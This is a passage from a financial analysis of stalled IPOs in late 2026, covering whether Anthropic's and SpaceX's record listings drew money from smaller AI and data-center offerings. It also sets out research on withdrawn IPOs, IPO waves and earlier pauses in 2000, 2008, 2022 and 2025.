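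### Whether the large sales took money from the small ones

Reuters reported in October that other companies were reluctant to compete with Anthropic, and the sums involved make this plausible. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $179 billion in their IPOs, compared with about $142 billion for all 397 American IPOs in 2021, a record year, by Renaissance Capital's count. The shares that Anthropic added at pricing and through the underwriters' option brought in $25 billion, about as much as the seven postponed companies with known targets had hoped to raise in total.

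Matías Braun and Borja Larrain studied 254 IPOs in emerging markets and reported in 2009 that shares similar to the new ones fell relative to others in the month of the sale, especially when the IPO was big. Investors seem to make room for a new share by selling similar ones. If the same happened in November, Anthropic's sale would have lowered the share prices of the listed AI companies that investors use to value the next IPO. The effect should be smaller in the American market, which is much larger and more open than the markets in the study.

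Companies also compete for the time of bankers and investors. Anthropic used 22 banks, including all five that SoftBank had hired for SB Energy. Fund managers who cover technology would have had to read Anthropic's prospectus in the two weeks before the roadshow, when DayOne also wanted their attention.

There is little direct evidence of where the money came from. Goldman Sachs clients had become net sellers of a group of AI shares by the end of October, according to EconoTimes. Funds could have been selling to free up cash for Anthropic or because they were worried about AI shares, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

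For small investors the data are better, and they suggest that Anthropic drew very little money from other investments. Individuals traded about $772 million of its shares on the first day, the most for any IPO debut since Vanda Research began keeping records in 2012, but less than 1% of what Anthropic raised. At the fund company Vanguard, only 0.2% of investors who manage their own accounts bought the shares that day, and the typical buyer put in 1.1% of a portfolio. If the buyers' accounts were of normal size, these purchases came to a few dollars for every $100,000 in all such accounts. SpaceX had attracted more than twice as large a proportion of these investors in June. These figures exclude shares that individuals received in the IPO itself, as well as purchases by pension funds and mutual funds, which matter far more to a company like SB Energy. Large American investment managers must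 publish their holdings as of 31 December by mid-February 2027, and those reports should show which shares the buyers of Anthropic sold.

The timing is a reason to doubt that competition was the main cause. Holtec, SB Energy, Oura, Firmus and AirTrunk stopped their listings four to eight weeks before Anthropic's roadshow began. Funds could have been saving cash for that long, but Firmus's critics pointed to its price and unfinished sites, and AirTrunk's wanted a higher yield. Competition is a better explanation for DayOne, which had hoped to list in November, and perhaps for Switch.

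Smaller companies did list in the weeks after SpaceX's IPO took $85.7 billion out of the market, but one of them, Standard Nuclear, had to cut its offering by more than half when it listed in July.

A large share sale by an AI lab can also help the lab's suppliers, because it makes the lab less likely to miss payments to them. "We've raised almost $120 billion. We think that positions us really well," Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told Bloomberg Television on the day of the listing. Nscale should have benefited more than anyone, since Anthropic is its largest customer. Yet two weeks later Nscale was planning to wait until 2027 to list. Anthropic will pay for computing power when Nscale's West Virginia campus can supply it, and Nscale still has to raise the money to build the campus.

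## What followed earlier postponements

Nscale hopes to list in 2027, and AirTrunk, DayOne and SB Energy may also try that year. In the samples researchers have followed, fewer than one in five companies that formally withdrew an IPO later listed. That rate is a poor guide to companies that only paused, because those that resume under the same filing count as ordinary completed IPOs.

### How many companies return

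Non-financial companies made 7,182 filings for American IPOs between 1985 and 2003 and withdrew 1,599 of them, or 22%, according to Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2011). Röynä's master's thesis, *Withdrawn IPOs returning to market* (2014), reports nearly the same proportion for the years up to 2011. European companies withdrew 12% of 2,808 filings between 2001 and 2015, according to Helbing, Lucey and Vigne's *The determinants of IPO withdrawal* (2019).

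The table shows what happened to three groups of companies after they withdrew.

| Group | Withdrawals | Listed later | Sold or merged | Stayed private | Became inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999–2004 | 588 | 13% | 42% | 36% | 11% |
| Europe, 2001–2015 | 334 | 7% | 33% | 37% | 22% |
| US patent holders, 1985–2003, after five years | 323 | 18% | 29% | – | – |

The first row comes from a 2013 study by Boeh and Dunbar. The second row gives European figures from *Sell Or Die*, by Helbing, Lucey and Vigne, which compares them with those in the first. The third row comes from Bernstein. In all three groups, more companies found a buyer than listed later. A sale need not be a failure. *Going Public with IPOs and SPAC Mergers*, by Huang, Ritter and Zhang (2024), says that most successful venture-backed companies are sold to a larger company in the same industry. Some owners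 look for a buyer while the IPO is under way, and withdraw because they have found one.

Holtec and Firmus fit these figures best among the autumn's companies because they formally withdrew, but even for them the comparison is loose. In a similar European sample, half the companies had assets of less than about €11 million. Very small companies are more likely to close, but they are much easier to buy than a company seeking $10 billion or $30 billion.

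*Second time lucky?* (Dunbar and Foerster, 2008) identifies venture capital backing and a reputable lead underwriter as the main predictors of a successful return. Röynä found the same over a longer period. In Europe, 13% to 14% of companies with private equity or venture capital backing later listed, compared with 5% of the others, but the underwriter's reputation made no difference. These traits are of little help in predicting which of the autumn's companies will return, because nearly all of them have well-known investors and banks.

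Lian and Wang (2009), in *Does the Market Incorporate Previous IPO Withdrawals When Pricing Second‐Time IPOs?*, found that companies returning after a withdrawn IPO sold at a significant discount to similar companies listing for the first time. Changing underwriters reduced the discount but didn't remove it. If the returning companies' shares had been priced too low, they should have done better afterwards, but long-run returns were similar for both groups, so the discount was probably fair on average.

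A company's owners can do as well after withdrawing an IPO as after listing. *Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* (2026), a working paper, covers 592 American companies that filed for an IPO and were eventually bought by another company. Of the 54 venture-backed companies that withdrew, 28% earned their investors more than the stock market would have for the same risk, compared with about 23% of those that listed. Of the 40 companies that withdrew and had no venture capital, only 13% did. Both groups of withdrawn companies are small, and the sample leaves out every company that never found a buyer.

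### Whether the market is the real reason

Most companies that withdraw a listing blame market conditions. In *Sell Or Die*, Helbing and colleagues argue that if this were the real cause, many more would return once the market improved. Their figures show that few return, but there are other explanations. Bernstein notes that a company may need several more years of fast growth to attract investors again, and that the first attempt may have damaged its reputation. Some companies no longer need the money or no longer exist.

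Another reason to believe companies that blame the market is that they do so more often in bad years. In 2008, 90% of companies that postponed or withdrew gave "unfavourable market conditions" as the reason, up from 61% the year before, according to Euromoney's *Equity market round up adverse market conditions hit IPO pipeline*. If the phrase were only an excuse, the share should have stayed about the same.

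Bernstein offers a better test, although he designed it to study how listing affects a company's inventions. Comparing listed companies with those that withdrew would be misleading, because better companies may be more likely to list. He therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. Companies can't foresee these movements, and those that ran into a sharp fall looked much like others that filed in the same year. The falls made some companies withdraw, so similar companies ended up listed or private almost at random.

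The table illustrates the method with invented scores for the quality of three companies' later inventions. If all three stayed private, the strong company would score 9, the middling one 6 and the weak one 3. Listing lowers each score by 3 points.

| Company | If the Nasdaq rises | If the Nasdaq falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 6 | Lists, scores 6 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 3 | Withdraws, scores 6 |
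| Weak | Withdraws, scores 3 | Withdraws, scores 3 |
| Average score | 4 | 5 |

The average is 1 point higher in the column where the market falls. Only one company in three changed its decision between the columns, so staying private must have added 3 points for that company. Comparing listed and withdrawn companies across both columns misleadingly suggests that listing helps, because the listed ones average 5 points and the withdrawn ones 4.

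In the real data, a simple comparison showed no difference between listed and withdrawn companies. With the Nasdaq method, Bernstein found that listing led other inventors to cite a company's patents about 44% less often, but hardly changed the number of patents. In the 2015 published version, he also reports that skilled inventors left after the IPO, though listed companies hired new ones and bought inventions from outside.

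*The Effects of Going Public on Firm Performance and Commercialization Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach on 3,467 attempted IPOs in Europe. Profitability fell after the attempt whether or not the company listed, which suggests that companies try to list when their results are unusually good. After using market movements to separate the effect of listing from selection, the paper found that listing raised profitability considerably. A company that stays private because of a bad month in the market may therefore produce better inventions but lower profits than if it had listed.

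Bernstein's sample of 1,811 companies with patents also allows an estimate of how often market falls led companies to withdraw. In total, 323 companies (18%) withdrew. The 25% of companies that faced the worst Nasdaq returns of their filing year were about 11 percentage points less likely to complete an IPO, which implies that roughly 26% of them withdrew, compared with 15% of the others. Sharp market falls would then explain about 50 of the 323 withdrawals, or one in six. This estimate is probably too low, because it misses smaller falls and the effect of a year that was bad throughout, such as 2000, when 95 of the withdrawals took place.

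Companies are sometimes right to blame the market, but about three-quarters of those that faced a sharp fall listed anyway. A fall is most likely to stop a sale that buyers already had reasons to avoid. In *The determinants of IPO withdrawal*, Helbing and colleagues found that European companies were more likely to withdraw if they were selling a large amount of stock, wanted the money to repay debt, or had a chief executive who also chaired the board. They were less likely to withdraw if insiders had agreed to keep their shares for longer. Firmus had put few limits on early selling by insiders, and some investors disliked the control that Holtec's chief executive would have kept.

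### Why IPOs come in waves

The number of IPOs varies far more than the economy does. In the United States, 845 companies listed in 1996 and only 87 in 2002, according to *Rational IPO Waves* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2005). Lowry tested several explanations in *Why does IPO volume fluctuate so much?* (2003) and found that companies' need for capital and investors' optimism both had large effects. Both were present in 2026, when many data center developers needed money at the same time and the spring rally in newly listed shares had raised sellers' hopes.

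Pástor and Veronesi showed that waves could arise even if investors never overpaid. In their model, the owner of a patent can list at once or wait for better conditions. Conditions improve in any of three ways:

- Investors accept a lower return, so they pay more for the same future profits.
- Investors expect companies in general to become more profitable.
- Investors become less certain how profitable new companies will be.

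When conditions improve enough, many owners who had been waiting list together.

Uncertainty about a company's growth rate raises its expected value. A company worth $1 that grows by 10% a year will be worth $2.59 after ten years. If it is equally likely to grow by 20% a year or not at all, it will be worth either $6.19 or $1, which is $3.60 on average. The average is higher because the faster growth adds more than the lack of growth takes away.

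The owner of a data center with one tenant and a fixed rent doesn't benefit in this way. The rent stays the same even if demand for AI is twice as high as expected, but the owner loses money if the building is finished late or the tenant can't pay. Uncertainty about AI could therefore have raised Anthropic's value while lowering SB Energy's.

The model implies that IPO waves should follow rising share prices and come before low returns. Pástor and Veronesi found both patterns in American data from 1960 to 2002. They also found the number of IPOs depended more on recent price changes than on how high prices were. This is harder to explain if owners simply list whenever shares are overpriced, though some may do so.

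### Whether postponements predict falling prices

Withdrawals mostly follow falling prices. In Bernstein's sample, in the two months after filing, the Nasdaq fell by an average of 6% for companies that later withdrew and rose by 3% for those that listed. In the working paper on venture capital, 24% of companies withdrew in weak IPO markets and 8% in strong ones.

A past fall is little help in predicting the next one. If the model is right, companies delay IPOs partly because investors are demanding high returns, which means shares are cheap. A shortage of IPOs should then be followed by higher returns than usual.

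Even the link between busy IPO markets and low later returns may be of little use to an investor. Paul Schultz argued in 2003 that it can appear when nobody can predict prices. If prices move at random and more companies list as prices rise, the largest number of IPOs will come just before a long rise ends. In hindsight the companies seem to have picked the peak, but they could not have known that prices were about to fall. Pástor and Veronesi disagree. In their model, owners list after investors have come to accept lower future returns, so a wave of IPOs does provide some information about those returns.

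### Pauses that ended quickly and pauses that did not

The Nasdaq peaked on 10 March 2000. According to figures that Huxiu quotes, American companies withdrew or delayed 20 IPOs in the first quarter of that year and 85 in the second. The number of companies that lowered their price ranges rose from 8 to 32. The magazine Wired reported on 19 April that, of 18 companies that had planned to list in one week that month, only one had listed on schedule.

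The search engine AltaVista, which had wanted to raise $280 million, was one of the companies whose listings were postponed. The internet investment company CMGI had bought most of it the year before for about $2.3 billion. AltaVista still had about 19 million visitors in December 2000, but it never listed, and in 2003 a rival agreed to buy it for about $140 million.

Listing at a lower price was no safer than postponing. 360networks, which was building an international fiber-optic network, cut its offering from $860 million to about $600 million and listed in April 2000. It filed for bankruptcy protection 14 months later.

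CoreWeave made a similar concession in March 2025. It had planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 but sold 37.5 million at $40, raising $1.5 billion instead of as much as $2.7 billion. Many commentators took this as a bad sign for AI shares. By late June, CoreWeave was trading above $180, several times what its first buyers had paid, though it fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The other company had also been building infrastructure with borrowed money and had to accept less than it wanted, but it was bankrupt within about a year.

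The pause of April 2025 was short. The payments company Klarna and the ticket seller StubHub had filed to list in March, but paused their listings when new American tariffs sent share prices down in early April. The United States suspended most of the tariffs within a week, and the main indexes were back at records by the end of June. The trading platform eToro, which had also paused, listed in May above its proposed price range. Klarna listed on 10 September at $40, also above its range, and StubHub a week later at $23.50, within its range.

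Klarna got roughly the $15 billion valuation that the press had reported in the spring, so the five-month wait seems to have cost its owners little. But by the end of 2025 both Klarna and StubHub were trading well below their IPO prices, so investors' willingness to buy when a postponed listing returns doesn't mean they are paying the right price.

The pause that began in 2022 lasted much longer. By Renaissance Capital's count, the number of American IPOs fell from 397 in 2021 to 71 in 2022, as interest rates rose quickly. The Nasdaq gained 43% in 2023, but few companies listed that year. The grocery delivery company Instacart dropped its plan to list in 2022, then went public in September 2023 at about $10 billion, a quarter of its 2021 private valuation. Reddit listed in March 2024, more than two years after its confidential filing, at $6.4 billion, down from a private valuation of $10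 billion. Its shares rose 48% on the first day. Rising share prices therefore didn't bring companies back until their owners accepted lower valuations than they had received privately. Reluctance to do so may also be the obstacle for Nscale and Firmus.

During the financial crisis, IPOs stopped almost completely, but only for a short time. The *2010 IPO Report* (2010) by the American law firm WilmerHale lists one IPO in the last quarter of 2008 and two in the first quarter of 2009. Ten companies listed in the following quarter, nine of them within or above their price ranges. An individual company's delay could last far longer than the market's. The Danish power company Dong Energy, now Ørsted, postponed a $3.1 billion IPO in 2008 and listed in 2016.

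| Pause | Main trigger | When listings resumed | Share prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2000 | Fall in internet shares | Many companies never listed | Nasdaq fell about another 70% by October 2002 |
| Late 2008 | Financial crisis | Second quarter of 2009 | Reached their low in March 2009, then rose strongly |
| 2022 | Rising interest rates | Gradually, from late 2023 | Fell during 2022, then rose strongly in 2023 |
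| April 2025 | Tariffs | May to September 2025 | Back at records by late June |

### The comparison with the dot-com peak

Huxiu compared the autumn's stalled listings with those of 2000 in its October survey. Interest rates rose in both periods. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. By mid-October 2026 it had raised the rate once, by a quarter of a point. In both periods companies also borrowed heavily to build infrastructure before most of the revenue had arrived, and equipment makers helped finance their customers. Firmus and SB Energy resemble 360networks more than they resemble AltaVista.

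In 2000, most of the withdrawals came after the Nasdaq had peaked. In 2026, Holtec, SB Energy and Oura postponed their listings while the large indexes were near their records, and the broad fall came later, in November. This makes the 2026 postponements look more like a warning than those of 2000. But Holtec's postponement, the first, followed a sharp fall in the reactor shares that mattered to its buyers.

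Private investors also played a larger part in 2026. In 1999, American IPO shares rose by about 70% on average on their first day, so public investors were bidding far more than sellers had asked. In 2026, valuations often rose most steeply before the IPO. Firmus was valued at A$1.85 billion in a private round in September 2025, and 13 months later it sought a valuation of almost A$44 billion from public investors, who refused. If such valuations prove too high, private funds and lenders will bear more of the losses, and buyers of newly listed shares will bear less.

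Counting EG Group and Bamboo, eight companies are known to have put off American listings between mid-September and late November 2026, compared with 85 in the second quarter of 2000. But the IPO market has also shrunk. Filings averaged 347 a year before 2001 and have averaged 93 since, according to the working paper on venture capital, so eight postponements now would be equivalent to about 30 then. The true number for 2026 is probably higher than eight, partly because the press looked mainly for companies linked to AI.

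There was a record IPO in 2000 as well, so Anthropic's success is a less clear difference between the two periods than it might seem. On 26 April, a week after Wired's report, AT&T sold $10.6 billion of shares linked to its mobile phone business at $29.50 each, the largest American IPO up to that time. By the end of the year the shares had fallen by about 40%, although the business had millions of paying customers. Investors' willingness to buy one very large company's shares did not mean that those shares or the rest of the market were safe.

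Earlier postponements are too few to show which way share prices will go. Prices were lower a year after the pauses of spring 2000 and early 2022 began, and higher a year after those of late 2008 and April 2025. Two falls in four cases are statistically compatible with a true frequency of falls anywhere from about 7% to 93%. If the 2022 pause is dated from October, when Instacart shelved its listing, the count becomes one fall in four. People also remember pauses that came before a crash better than those that didn't. For example, the cluster of troubled American IPOs in February 2026 came only four months before SpaceX's record sale.
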